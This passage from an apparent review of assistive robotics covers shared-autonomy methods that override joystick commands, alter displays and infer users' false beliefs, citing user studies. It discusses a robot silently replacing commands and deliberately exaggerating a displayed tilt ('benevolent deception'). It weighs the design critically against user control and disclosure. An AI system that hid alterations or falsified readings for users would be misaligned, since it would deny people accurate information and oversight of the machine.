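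In this scheme, the person changes their action because they have learned a relevant fact, as correcting a false belief requires. But the robot has to identify which fact the person is missing, and enough rounds must remain for the lesson to be worthwhile. The method is also unsuitable when a single failure does serious harm.

### When the worse choice is dangerous

The main argument for mutual adaptation is that it leaves the final decision to the user. Anyone who wants the left bottle can keep pushing left, and the robot will normally comply. This protects people with informed preferences, such as someone who likes a particular cracked cup, though they have to push more. That seems reasonable when the worst outcome is clearing two bottles in the wrong order.

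Giving way to users who insist is a poor safeguard against a dangerous mistake, because insisting isn't evidence of being right. Someone who doesn't know that an item is heavy may insist on stacking it on a fragile one just as firmly as someone who has checked that it is light. In a table-carrying experiment with 43 participants, Nikolaidis found that people were more likely to switch to the robot's choice if they trusted the robot more at the start and were less confident in their own ability. The robot would therefore tend to give way to confident users and override hesitant ones, whether or not they were right.

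People also learn that insisting works. In the second half of that experiment, only 13 percent of those who had insisted in the first half switched, even though their trust in the robot had grown. In another experiment, 58 people carried the table and then had to pass the robot in a hallway. Of those who had insisted with the table, 79 percent insisted again in the hallway. One participant explained, "I knew that the robot would change if I stood my ground". Half of those who had followed the robot with the table also insisted in the hallway, so adaptability isn't a fixed trait. A user who has got their way over harmless choices will have less reason to pay attention when the robot resists a dangerous one.

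A designer could make the robot more persistent by changing the rewards. If the worse goal were worth 0 points instead of 10, the better one would justify 34 steps of disagreement at 0.32 points each, which is longer than the whole task takes. The robot would almost never give way and would behave like the one that participants trusted least.

The robot's behaviour is just as sensitive to the penalty for disagreement. In simulations with the original rewards, Nikolaidis found that the robot always ignored the user when the penalty was below 0.32 and nearly always complied when it was 0.45 or higher. The penalty used in the experiment lies right at the edge of this narrow range. Nikolaidis suggests varying the penalty from one situation to another, or having the robot estimate the user's trust instead of protecting it indirectly through a penalty. With a varying penalty, the robot could defer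 to the user on the order of the bottles but not on the fragile item, provided the designer knew in advance which choices were dangerous.

*Human-centric digital twins in industry 5.0*, a review of factory systems that adapt to their workers, recommends a similar division. Machines may make low-risk, reversible adjustments automatically, while decisions with serious consequences should need human confirmation or stay under certified safety control. When the user has a false belief, asking for confirmation helps only if the request includes information the user lacks, since someone who thinks the heavy item is light will confirm that they want it on top.

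## Acting on the movement the user expected

A user who overshoots a bottle because the arm is faster than they expected has chosen the right goal and knows where the bottle is. Their mistake is about how the arm responds to a command, and in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* Reddy and colleagues correct only for that mistake. The command may be close to the best one under the user's internal dynamics model. A robot that has learned this model can work out which movement the user expected and make it instead of the one the command would normally produce.

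When the wheelchair driver lets go of the stick at the door frame, a chair that follows the literal command keeps rolling, while one that follows the driver's expectation applies the brakes.

### Learning what the user expects

The usual way to learn how a machine moves is to record its state, the command and the next state. This doesn't work for the user's expectations, because the state they expected often never came about. Reddy and colleagues therefore infer the expectations from the commands alone, using training tasks whose rewards the robot knows. They use the same noisily rational user as Javdani and colleagues, but with rewards in place of costs, so the probability of a command, *P*(*u* | *s*), is proportional to exp(*Q*). The difference lies in *Q*:

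$$Q(s,u) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \hat T(\cdot \mid s,u)}\big[R(s,u,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

This is the soft Bellman equation, which relates the value of a command to the value of the state it leads to. *Q* is the value of giving command *u* in state *s*, *V* is again the soft value function, *R* is the reward for one step, and γ discounts later rewards. The next state *s′* comes from $\hat T$, the user's internal dynamics model, rather than from *T*, the real dynamics. Most work on inferring what people want sets $\hat T$ equal to *T* and infers the reward, whereas here the reward is known and $\hat T$ must be inferred.

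The method, called inverse soft Q-learning, looks for the internal dynamics that make the recorded commands most likely. It adjusts $\hat T$ and a separate *Q* for each training task to minimize

$$\sum_i \sum_{(s,u)} -\log P_i(u \mid s) \;+\; \frac{\rho}{2} \sum_i \sum_{s,u} \delta_i(s,u)^2$$

where *i* numbers the tasks and δ is the difference between the two sides of the soft Bellman equation. The first term rewards a good fit to the commands. The second, weighted by ρ, keeps the *Q* values consistent with the internal dynamics. If there are too many states to check, the method checks a random sample.

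In an invented example of the fit, a fully pushed joystick moves a robot's hand at 10 cm per second, but the user expects half that speed. To reach a cup 5 cm away, the user pushes all the way for one second and overshoots by 5 cm. Suppose the user can only choose between a full and a half push, and loses one point for every 2.5 cm between the hand and the cup when the second ends. At the real speed, a full push scores −2 and a half push 0, so a noisily rational user would choose the full push with a probability of 0.12. At the speed the user expects, the scores are 0 and −1, and the probability is 0.73. Each such full push therefore makes the half-speed model about six times as likely relative to the real one.

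One training task is not enough to identify the user's internal model, because many models can explain the same commands. If the only task is to reach one particular cup, the fitted model may be one in which the user expects every command to lead straight to that cup, so no command would count as a mistake. Adding a second cup elsewhere helps to rule out this model, since the same command from the same position can't lead straight to both cups.

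Reddy and colleagues also use a prior that ties the internal dynamics to the real ones:

$$\hat T(s' \mid s,u) = \sum_{a} T(s' \mid s,a)\, f(a \mid s,u)$$

Here *f* is the probability that a user who gives command *u* intends the movement that action *a* actually produces. The model assumes that the user may be wrong about which command produces which movement, but expects only movements the machine can make. This suits a user who has mixed up left and right, but fits less well if the user expects a heavy arm to stop instantly and no action can make it do so.

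### Choosing the real action

Once the robot has the internal model, it no longer needs the reward or a list of goals. It treats the next state that the user expects as what the user wants, and chooses the action

$$a = \arg\min_{a'} \; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat T(\cdot \mid s,u) \,\big\|\, T(\cdot \mid s,a')\big)$$

Reddy and colleagues call this step internal-to-real dynamics transfer. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero if they are the same. In the invented example, suppose both predictions are bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The divergence is then half the squared distance between their centres. The user pushes all the way and expects the hand to move 5 cm in the next second. A full push would actually move it 10 cm, giving a divergence of 12.5. A half push would move it 5 cm, giving a divergence of zero, so the robot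 carries out a half push. If the user had expected twice the real speed, the arm would fall short even at its top speed.

The rule depends only on the current state and command, so it avoids a problem with hindsight optimization, in which old commands continue to count as evidence for a goal. A user who has been pushing toward a mug's old position and then notices the mug elsewhere can change direction without resistance from the robot. But until then, the robot moves toward the old position, as any other machine would, because the user expects that movement.

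### Simulated users with scrambled controls

Reddy and colleagues used simulations to compare the learned model with the simulated user's actual beliefs. In a grid of 49 squares, one simulated user confused the four direction buttons in the same way everywhere, so that pressing "left" might move them down. Another confused them differently from square to square. The method recovered the first user's beliefs more easily. Accuracy rose with the number of training tasks, and the prior helped most when the confusion was the same everywhere.

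In a second simulation, the user steered a point toward a target as if each key set its speed, when in fact each key accelerated it. Without assistance, the point swung back and forth around the target or left the area. The method correctly inferred that the user assumed direct control of speed and no inertia, and with its assistance the point tended to go straight to the target. The method used 1,000 demonstrations for each of 49 training tasks, far more than a person could be expected to give.

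The grid experiments also tested whether a robot could learn what a mistaken user wants. A standard method learned the wrong rewards when it assumed the user's beliefs were correct, but it learned accurate ones when it used the internal dynamics inferred from the training tasks. A method that estimated beliefs and rewards together did much worse, which reflects a general limit on inferring both from behaviour.

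### Twelve people landing a spacecraft

For the study with people, Reddy and colleagues used Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a craft between two flags. The flags could be in nine places, each giving a separate training task. Twelve people with an average age of 24 practised for 9 to 18 rounds, then played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without. Some played the assisted rounds first and others played them second.

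The game's physics depends on seven settings, including engine power and game speed. The researchers drew 100 random combinations and used the method to estimate how likely each was to match what players expected. Game speed affected these estimates far more than the other settings did. The players' commands made the most sense for a game that was slower than the real one and had weaker forces, and players did seem to underestimate gravity.

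Assistance significantly raised participants' rate of successful landings and lowered their crash rate (*p* < 0.0001 for both). The *F*(1,11) values, 109.58 for successes and 126.33 for crashes, imply that the average change in each rate was about three times its standard deviation across participants. Such a consistent effect is rare in this field, even with twelve people. The craft moved 30 percent more slowly on average, and the rate of actions rose from 18 to 84 per minute, which helped participants stabilize the flight.

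Participants also rated ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The most relevant were:

| Statement | Unassisted | Assisted | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 | < 0.001 |
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 | < 0.001 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 | < 0.01 |
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 | > 0.05 |
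| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 | < 0.01 |

Even with assistance, participants tended to report that they had crashed, so the game remained hard. They also felt that they understood its physics better, although the physics hadn't changed. The assistance made the craft behave more as they expected, which left their false belief in place. A user who switched off such assistance on a real robotic arm would probably make the same errors as before.

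### Feeling in control of an altered command

Without assistance, participants mostly agreed that the game carried out their actions but disagreed that it carried out their intended actions. A key press fired the thruster as it should, but the craft then moved in a way they hadn't intended. Assistance nearly closed the gap between the two ratings, and the rating for actions didn't fall, even though the assistance could replace any key press.

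In the grasping and feeding studies of hindsight optimization, by contrast, users felt less in control with the more helpful system. One plausible reason is that those users saw the arm make movements they hadn't planned, whereas this assistance aims at the movement the user expects next. An override may reduce the user's sense of control only slightly if its result looks like what the user meant to do. This approach doesn't help when a wheelchair has to stop for a box its driver hasn't seen, because the wheelchair must prevent the movement the driver expects.

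Better landings could also explain the ratings. In *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015) had 17 students use two keys to steer a moving dot into a square. The dot responded after 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds. In half of the trials, once the dot was heading roughly toward the square, the computer ignored commands that would have turned it away. At the two longer delays, the students reached the square sooner with this help and felt more in control, although the computer ignored 43.5 and 50.4 percent of their commands. Only one student noticed that the computer was ignoring commands. At the shortest delay, the computer ignored 31.5 percent of commands, and neither the students' performance nor their sense of control changed significantly.

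Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe (2018), in *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency*, varied success independently of steering. Their participants also moved a dot to a target, but the target changed colour unpredictably, and its colour when the dot arrived decided whether the trial counted as a success. People felt they had been more in control after successes than after failures, though their steering had been almost the same in both.

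The rise from 2.75 to 5.25 may partly reflect pleasure at landing more often. If that were the whole explanation, one might expect the rating for literal actions to rise as much, and it rose by only 0.67 points. But Reddy and colleagues didn't test whether the two increases differed. Comparing ratings with and without assistance after crashes only would be more informative.

In the dot experiment, students felt more in control while their actual control shrank, so questionnaires may not show how much control users have over a robot that overrides their commands. Users who don't notice that a machine is changing their commands also have no reason to correct their beliefs about it.

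### A false belief or too little time

Players of a fast game may know the physics and still react too late. A reviewer for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2018) asked, in a review published with the paper, whether users might act poorly only because they can't choose the right action in time. Assuming that users believe the game runs more slowly than it does would explain such errors just as well. Reddy and colleagues themselves suggest that people who know the real dynamics may plan with a simpler model because the full one is too much work.

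The study can't show whether players misunderstood the physics or just found the game too fast, because it compared the assistance only with no assistance. Slowing the craft down for everyone might have helped as much. This is more of a concern because each participant's assistance was trained on earlier participants' unassisted play, and a later check found that the participant's own play led to the same model. Everyone may have shared the same false belief, but a game that was too fast for everyone would give the same result. The cause makes little difference to the player as long as the assistance works, but it matters to a designer who hopes to correct the error by explaining the physics, because that would help only someone with a false belief.

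Experiments on monkeys give better evidence that wrong internal models cause errors. Golub, Yu and Chase (2015), in *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, trained two monkeys to steer a cursor through a brain-machine interface, which turned the activity of neurons in the motor cortex into movement. The experimenters knew the exact rule for this conversion because they had set it. They estimated the rule that each monkey seemed to be assuming, and found that the mismatch between the two rules explained about 65 percent of the cursor's aiming errors. The monkeys reached almost every target, so the mismatch persisted in skilled users. But the method explained the errors only when it used the activity of many neurons, and failed when it was fitted to the cursor's movements alone. A robot gets far less information from a joystick or sip-and-puff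 switch than dozens of neurons provide.

Gopinath and colleagues object that the internal dynamics approach treats every poor command as the result of a wrong model and never shares control, since the machine always issues its own version of the command. Using a sip-and-puff switch, they measure errors from a wrong model separately from slips. In one test, the user sees a movement on a screen and chooses the sip or puff that should produce it, so mistakes suggest a wrong idea of the controls. In the other, the user is told on screen which sip or puff to produce, so mistakes suggest slips. The system then blocks or replaces a command only when it can infer with confidence what the user meant.

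Ten people used this system to steer a simulated robot. It significantly reduced the time they took, the number of mode switches and their frustration. But participants had practised the controls until they were proficient, so the study provides better evidence about slips than about false beliefs.

### Training tasks and direct questions

Another reviewer in the NeurIPS reports asked how, without a game's score, one would get a person to pursue a known reward with a real machine. For a robot arm, a calibration session in which the user reaches for marked points on a table might be enough.

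The user would have to see the marks correctly. Suppose the mark is on the right, but the user thinks it is on the left and pushes left. The fit assumes that the user knows where the mark is, so the obvious explanation is that the user expects a left push to move the hand right. The robot would then turn later left pushes into movements to the right. Reddy's doctoral thesis, *Building Assistive Sensorimotor Interfaces through Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (2022), puts both kinds of error into one formula for the user's behaviour, with one term for what the user thinks the situation is and another for what they think a command will do. However, separate algorithms learn the two terms, and the one for the situation changes what the user sees instead of what the machine does. The thesis's studies with people used games, simulated navigation and a quadcopter, but no assistive arm or wheelchair.

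The dynamics models also have to be simple. Those in the 2018 paper's continuous tasks have at most seven parameters, and according to the paper, using more would require a better way to choose among models that fit equally well. An arm with seven joints could easily need more, because its response depends on its posture and on what it is holding.

A robot can also ask users what they expect. In *Learning User-Preferred Mappings for Intuitive Robot Control* (Li, Losey and colleagues, 2020), a robot arm makes a few movements and the user says which joystick direction should go with each. A neural network learns from the answers how to convert the user's inputs. The answers may depend on the situation, since pushing forward could mean "reach for the cup" when the robot's hand is empty and "pour" when it holds the cup. To limit the number of questions, the researchers build in three assumptions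 about what people find natural: a larger push should move the hand farther, the opposite push should undo the movement, and the same push should do similar things in nearby positions.

In Li and colleagues' tests on manipulation tasks, this approach improved performance and users' opinions compared with a mapping set by the designers. It doesn't require known rewards or working out whether an error came from a false belief or from haste. Li and colleagues treat the user's expectation as a preference, which is reasonable when the designers' own mapping is arbitrary. But their model includes only the arm's joint positions, not its speeds, so it can't represent a user who underestimates momentum.

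### Users who learn

The 2018 method assumes that the user's beliefs stay the same. Alternating the order of the two conditions in the Lunar Lander study balances the average effect of practice, but it doesn't make this assumption true, and a real user's beliefs could change over years of using the machine. In the half-speed example, suppose the user works out the arm's real speed and now gives a half push to move 5 cm in a second. A robot that still assumes the old belief interprets this as an intention to move 2.5 cm, so its assistance makes the hand stop short, which is the kind of error it was meant to prevent.

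Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, do not assume that the user's internal model stays fixed. They train a neural network to predict how that model changes with each movement the person sees. The robot then chooses actions that bring the model closer to how the robot actually behaves, while interfering as little as possible. The 2018 assistance instead makes the robot behave as the user expects.

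They tested this on a real robot arm with seven joints. Participants pointed with a finger to guide the robot's hand through four points in a diamond, while software made the arm drift in one direction. Twelve people provided data for the learning model, and another ten used the arm with and without teaching. With teaching, the robot's action and the user's command each had a weight of one half. Early on, the robot exaggerated the drift so that users would notice it. Users' commands were significantly closer to the best possible ones with teaching than without it (*p* = 0.001).

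Participants' ratings of their own performance and of how well they understood the arm did not change significantly, perhaps because each attempt lasted only about a minute. In Lunar Lander, by contrast, people had reported understanding the physics better even though nobody had taught it to them. Tian and colleagues had to judge understanding from the quality of the commands because they could not observe the belief itself. Their way of teaching also takes the arm off the intended path, since it exaggerates the arm's drift. This is harmless above an empty table but could cause a spill if the arm were holding a cup of hot coffee.

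## Changing the display so that the user sees the situation correctly

A robot can also exaggerate something on a screen without changing the arm's path. In *Assisted Perception*, Reddy and colleagues present assistive state estimation, which carries out every command exactly as the user gives it and changes only what the user sees or hears. The method is for someone who misjudges the situation, whereas their earlier method corrected the actions of someone who misjudged the controls. It works only when the user perceives the scene through a machine, such as an operator watching a camera feed or a blind person listening to a phone describe a room.

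### Choosing what to show

The robot uses its sensor readings to compute *b*(*s*), the probability of each situation *s*. A model of the user predicts $\hat b_H$, the probabilities the user will have in mind after a given observation. The robot then presents the observation that brings the two closest together:

$$\tilde o = \arg\min_{o'} \; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(b(s) \,\big\|\, \hat b_H(s \mid o')\big)$$

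If the robot is certain of the situation, this means picking the observation that makes the user most confident of the truth. Suppose a blind user could be at any of ten spots in a building, all equally likely as far as they know, and the phone can name one object at a time. A potted plant is visible from five of the spots and a piano from only one. Hearing "plant" leaves five possibilities and a divergence of log 5, or about 1.6. Hearing "piano" leaves one possibility and a divergence of zero, so the phone should name the piano. But if the user doesn't know where the piano stands, hearing "piano" rules out none of the ten spots. The divergence is then log 10, or about 2.3, and the plant is the better choice.

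The rule doesn't depend on the user's goal. A user who knows where they are can head for the kitchen or the exit without the robot having to guess which. The robot therefore can't become confident of a wrong goal, as a robot that infers goals does when a bowl is where the mug used to be.

### Learning how the user perceives

The robot learns the user model from earlier attempts. After each one, the user says what they were trying to do, and the robot computes a near-optimal policy π for that task. It then looks for the model of perception that makes the recorded commands most likely, assuming that the user acted sensibly given what they believed:

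$$P(u \mid \text{observations}) = \sum_s \pi(u \mid s)\; \hat b_H(s \mid \text{observations})$$

Suppose a user looking for the exit, which is to the left of the piano, hears "piano" and turns right. A person who knows where the piano is might turn right with a probability of 0.1, and a person who doesn't with a probability of 0.5. The wrong turn therefore multiplies the odds that the user doesn't know where the piano is by five. The robot can draw this conclusion only if it knows the goal, because the user might have wanted something on the right. Asking the user afterwards settles the goal, so the robot can treat the turn as evidence about the user's beliefs.

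### Four tasks

Twelve people did four tasks. In the first two, digit recognition and driving, the researchers told the robot in advance what limited the user's perception. In the other two, the robot had to learn it.

The digit task used images of handwritten digits, each with 28 rows of pixels. The image appeared one row at a time, and people guessed the digit after each row. The robot could see the whole image and chose the most informative row, often one near the middle with a lot of ink. People recognized the digits much sooner than when the rows appeared from top to bottom. The advantage over random order was small, with 74.2 percent of guesses right against 71.7 percent. This difference was statistically significant (*p* < 0.01), but the evidence is probably weaker than the *p*-value suggests. The test seems to have counted thousands of guesses as independent, although successive guesses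 about the same digit are closely related.

In a car-racing game, the video alternated between a quarter-second of live images and a quarter-second freeze on the last image. Players noticed the delay but still steered as if the picture were current. The robot got the same delayed video, but during each freeze it predicted the car's present position from the last images and the player's steering, and drew the view from that position. Players scored much higher with this help (*F*(1,11) = 41.01, *p* < 0.001), and the average gain was almost twice its standard deviation across players.

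In the navigation task, participants moved through a simulated building of 25 squares that they could not see. A line of text named one object in front of them, and they had a map showing where some objects stood. A third of the 78 kinds of object stood in only one place but were missing from the map. Another third were on the map but stood in several places. The rest were on the map and stood in only one place, so participants could work out exactly where they were only from these. A robot that assumed participants knew every object kept naming unique objects that weren't on their map. The learning version correctly estimated that participants gave those objects zero weight and switched to unique objects that were on the map. With this version, participants reached their goals significantly faster than without assistance (*F*(1,11) = 18.02, *p* < 0.01).

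The navigation result matters most for correcting false beliefs. Everything the non-learning robot said was true and, by its own map, highly informative, yet participants rated its guidance 5.50 out of 7 for helpfulness, not significantly different from the 6.00 for unassisted text. When the robot used the learned model, the rating was 6.92. To correct someone, a robot therefore has to know both the truth and which facts the person can connect to what they already know, which this robot inferred from participants' movements. The conditions were favorable, though, because the experimenters had created the gap in everyone's map and the robot's model contained only that one unknown. Even so, they had to pool data from several participants because one person's data were too noisy.

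The last task was a version of Lunar Lander in which players used two side thrusters to keep the craft level. The craft was hard to see against the background, so players relied on a line that showed its tilt. The robot inferred from their play that they underestimated the tilt shown by the line, so it tilted the line more than the craft. For example, if a player perceives only three quarters of the displayed tilt, a line at 8 degrees lets them correctly perceive that the craft is tilted 6 degrees. The exaggeration differed from player to player. The craft's average tilt fell significantly (*F*(1,11) = 6.30, *p* < 0.05), but the improvement was much less consistent than in the driving game.

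In both tasks with a learned model, that assistance always came last because the robot needed data from the earlier rounds. Practice could explain some of the improvement, but Reddy and colleagues show that performance was fairly constant without assistance and improved sharply when assistance began.

It is less clear that the lander players came to see the tilt more accurately. In the robot's model, the right response to any tilt, however slight, is to fire a thruster against it at once. A player who saw a slight tilt correctly but chose to wait would have looked to the robot like one who underestimated it, and an exaggerated line might make either of them fire sooner. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that they could measure beliefs only in simulated users. In a simulated house, the typical probability that such a user gave to their true position rose from about 18 to 49 percent. Researchers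 can ask real people what they believe. *Inferring Belief States in Partially-Observable Human-Robot Teams* (2024) does this, and compares participants' answers with a robot's predictions of what they believe about their surroundings.

### How much control users felt they had

Participants rated statements about each task from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

| Task | Statement | Unassisted | Assisted | *p* |
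|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Could keep the car on the road | 1.67 | 3.75 | < 0.0001 |
| Driving | Could anticipate the consequences of steering | 2.25 | 4.17 | < 0.001 |
| Driving | Could tell that the picture was sometimes delayed | 6.83 | 4.25 | < 0.001 |
| Navigation | Could often infer own position and orientation | 5.50 | 6.83 | < 0.01 |
| Lander | Could tell when the craft was tilted | 5.67 | 6.33 | < 0.05 |
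| Lander | Could straighten the craft in time | 4.42 | 4.58 | > 0.05 |

Drivers felt better able to keep the car on the road and foresee what their steering would do. Lander players found the tilt easier to see but did not feel significantly better able to correct it. None of the statements covered whether users felt that the machine's movements were their own doing.

*AssistDLO* (Güler, Manschitz and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how much in control users felt. Twenty-two people wearing virtual-reality headsets untangled knots with two remote robot arms. Without assistance, they saw only a flat camera picture. Visual assistance added a three-dimensional image of the rope. Two other modes included this image but also changed the arms' movements, one by linear blending and the other by keeping the grippers from pushing loose rope aside. Participants' average ratings of how much in control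 they felt were 5.89 out of 7 with visual assistance, 5.68 with no assistance, 4.67 with blending and 4.94 with the other method. Since all three assisted modes showed the rope image, the altered movements probably caused the lower ratings.

Visual assistance cut the average time for successful trials from 115 to 91 seconds, but it didn't help beginners succeed more often. They untangled the rope in 67 percent of trials with visual assistance alone and in 88 percent when the robot also guided the grippers around loose rope. Experienced operators preferred the visual assistance. A better view helps people who can already act on it, but a beginner may still fail to grasp the rope after seeing it correctly.

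### When the robot's own picture is wrong

Changing the display and leaving the commands alone gives the user the final say, but the robot supplies the information they use to decide. If the robot wrongly records a mug as being on the left of a table and draws it there on the user's screen, the user will steer left. Under policy blending, a user who could see the table would have steered against the robot's mistake. An altered display can remove that safeguard, because the user no longer has an independent view.

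In the driving task, assistance gave players a better idea of where the car was but made them less aware that the video was delayed, although the delay hadn't changed. A predicted image also can't contain anything that came into view after the last real image, so a remote driver could see a clear road when there is a pedestrian on it. In simulations with longer delays, the robot's predictions became less accurate and assisted users drove worse.

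General-purpose video models don't yet solve this. Khalil and Kwon (2026), in *Towards Generative Predictive Display for Vision-Based Teleoperation*, tested five of them on simulated driving at 15 images per second. No model combined accuracy, stability over eight predicted images and enough speed for live use. They did not adapt the models to driving, whereas the 2020 system used a model trained on the game, so a specialized model might do better.

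The user model can fail even when the robot's sensors work correctly. The lander model had two parameters and considered only one angle, but a model for someone reaching for a mug would have to track their beliefs about every relevant object. The 2024 work on belief states suggests a way to do this. Its robot updates the user's predicted beliefs only with things inside the user's field of view, so if someone moves a mug behind the user's back, the prediction still has it in its old place. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) similarly keeps separate object maps for the robot and the person in real surroundings. In the 2024 version, the robot takes the user's supposed observations from its own record, so any mistake in that record also distorts its estimate of the user's beliefs.

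### A false reading that produces a true belief

Most of the assistance in the four tasks was honest in a plain sense. In the digit and navigation tasks, the robot chose which true observations to show, and in the driving task it showed its best guess at the present view. Only the lander's line gave a false reading when the robot had the true one. *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction* (Adar, Tan and Teevan, 2013) calls deception benevolent when it is meant to benefit the user as well as the developer. The lander's line fits that description if players take it to show the actual tilt.

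Whether a changed display misleads the user depends on what the user knows. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies an assistant that shares the user's goals and can affect what the user observes. The paper proves that a user who knows the assistant's policy can still form well-calibrated beliefs, even when the assistant withholds information. A naive user, in the paper's sense, sees a thermometer reading of 37 degrees and assumes that the temperature is 37 degrees. A user who knew exactly how the lander's line exaggerates the tilt could work out the true tilt. But the method assumes a naive user, because it chooses the exaggeration to cancel an error in how the user reads the line.

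Emmons and colleagues also prove that an assistant with a free and unlimited channel to the user never has to obscure observations to pass on what it knows. This supports telling the user in words. But they caution that messages take time and can be misunderstood. Someone landing a craft in ten seconds can't read an explanation of its tilt. The robot could explain the altered display beforehand, though, much as car makers engrave a warning on side mirrors that objects may be closer than they appear.

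People seem to object more to hidden behavior by a robot than to a kind falsehood about the world. Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, asked 498 people to each judge one of three stories. Readers generally approved of a robot that told a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her dead husband would be home soon. They approved least of a cleaning robot that secretly filmed a guest. An exaggerated tilt line resembles the lie about the husband, but concealing that the robot alters the display is a little like the secret filming. The comparison is loose, since secret filming also invades privacy, and an operator, unlike the woman in the story, can use the truth.

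### What disclosure does to the effect

Experiments on movement suggest that designers can tell users about the exaggeration without losing all of its benefit. In *Effect of explicit visual feedback distortion on human gait*, Kim and Mugisha (2014) had nine people walk on a treadmill while two bars showed the length of their left and right steps. They made the right bar too tall, told the walkers so, and asked them to keep walking evenly. When the bar was 16 percent too tall, left steps were about 4 percent longer than right ones, and the walkers said afterwards that they hadn't noticed any change. The effect was somewhat stronger in an earlier group that didn't know about the distortion.

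Reaching experiments in *Task Instructions and the Need for Feedback Correction* suggest the same for quick reactions. People corrected a movement more strongly when the screen magnified their error, and only slightly less strongly when they were told to control their hidden hand instead of the cursor. But once they knew that the hand and cursor could diverge, the display no longer consistently influenced how they adapted their next reach. Telling users that a display exaggerates their error may therefore preserve much of its immediate help but weaken what they learn from it.

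A designer could also avoid the false reading. According to *Higher visual gain contributions to bilateral motor synergies and force control*, people typically control the force of their hands better when a display shows it on a larger scale. A tilt gauge with widely spaced, correctly labelled marks would make a small tilt easy to see while still showing the true angle. Reddy and colleagues did not compare their line with such a gauge, so the lander result doesn't show that a false reading was necessary.

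### Users who correct for the exaggeration

The method assumes that users keep reading the display the same way after the robot starts to alter it. When the craft tilts by 6 degrees, the robot shows a tilt of 8 to the player who perceives three quarters of the tilt on the screen, and the player correctly perceives 6. If the player then learns that the line exaggerates by a third and mentally scales the tilt down, they arrive at 4.5 degrees, the same wrong estimate they would have made without assistance. Because the robot retrains its model after each round, it would infer that the player perceives even less than before and would turn the line to nearly 11 degrees. The exaggeration would keep growing if the player kept discovering it and correcting for it.

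Too much exaggeration can also do harm. Rehabilitation researchers have long magnified people's errors on purpose. *Using visual feedback distortion to alter coordinated pinching patterns for robotic rehabilitation* (Matsuoka, Brewer and Klatzky, 2007), for example, tried this on the finger movements of 51 able-bodied people. *Error Fields*, a more recent work on such training, notes that magnifying errors can speed up learning but harms it outside a suitable range.

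A user who adapts through practice is less of a problem. They can learn how much thrust goes with each position of the line from how the craft responds, and they don't need to know the true angle. Reddy and colleagues report that this kind of adaptation tends to improve performance. Users can adapt only if the exaggeration stays the same long enough to learn, which is an argument against retraining the model after every round.

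### Users who look at the scene directly

People who drive a wheelchair or use an arm mounted on one look directly at their surroundings, so the robot has no picture to alter unless they wear augmented-reality glasses. The chair can warn of a box with a sound or a light, but it can't make the box look closer. The method works better for drivers with low vision who already rely on spoken descriptions of their surroundings, because the chair can choose which object to mention.

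An accurate camera image may not be enough to correct the operator. The image may already show the moved mug in its new place while the operator steers toward its old place from memory, in which case the robot would have to highlight the mug. An accurate image also doesn't help an operator who guides the arm toward an unstable grasp, unless the robot can predict that the bottle will slip and show that as well.

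## Commands that fit no goal the robot knows

An operator who steers from memory toward a mug that has since been moved may be heading for a bare patch of table, and no goal on the robot's list explains that command. Someone who wants to wipe up a spill there would give the same command. The command alone therefore doesn't show whether the operator has a false belief or knows something the robot doesn't.

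A robot that uses ordinary goal inference can't represent either case. Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey (2022) point out in *SARI* that it treats an unfamiliar command as a mistake and steers toward a goal it knows. In one of their trials, the robot knew about a notepad and a tape, and the participant wanted to open a drawer next to the notepad. The robot inferred with high confidence that the notepad was the target, and the arm got stuck.

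*Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an incomplete list of goals can hinder users. Eighteen people used a real robot arm to grasp an object that stood behind and between two others, but the robot's list contained only the two in front. People took longer with this assistance than without it, rated their frustration at 5.28 out of 7 compared with 1.61 without it, and never preferred it. The researchers designed the task to be easy without assistance and hard for a robot with that list, so the result shows a bad case, not a typical one. When the robot found its goals with a camera on its hand, frustration was 2.11, though 38 percent of participants still preferred to steer alone.

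### Scoring the best explanation

Confidence-Aware Shared Autonomy (CASA), which Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, developed, checks whether even the likeliest goal explains the user's movement. It starts from the noisily rational user and Dragan and Srinivasa's detour cost. Most schemes fix the user's noise level in advance. CASA estimates it separately for each goal *g*:

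$$\hat\beta_g = \frac{t\,k}{2\,(\lambda + \text{detour}_g)}$$

Here *t* is the number of time steps so far, *k* is the number of components in each command, and λ is a constant that keeps the score finite when the user moves perfectly. A high β means that the movement fits the goal well, whereas in the formula from Milli and colleagues it meant a noisy user. The formula includes *t* because even a user with a known goal makes more errors the longer they steer.

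The score of the likeliest goal then sets the robot's weight in the usual blending formula:

$$\alpha = 1 - \min(1,\; 1/\hat\beta)$$

Suppose a user has given four commands with three components each, and λ is small enough to ignore. The movement so far is a detour of 12 if the user wants the cup and 15 if they want the bottle. CASA's scores for these goals are 0.5 and 0.4, so the robot's weight is zero and the user has full control. A scheme that fixed β at 1 and compared only the detours would give the cup a probability of 0.95, about 20 times the bottle's, and a robot that set its weight by that probability would head for the cup. If the detour to the cup were only 1.2, CASA's score for the cup would be 5 and the robot's weight would be 0.8.

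If every goal's score falls below a threshold, the robot infers that a goal is missing from its list and asks the user to demonstrate it. It learns a cost function from the demonstrations by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the costs that would make the demonstrated behavior sensible. The cost function is a neural network, so it can represent a skill such as pouring as well as a place to reach. The robot then adds the new goal to its list and scores it like any other.

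### Reaching and pouring with a simulated arm

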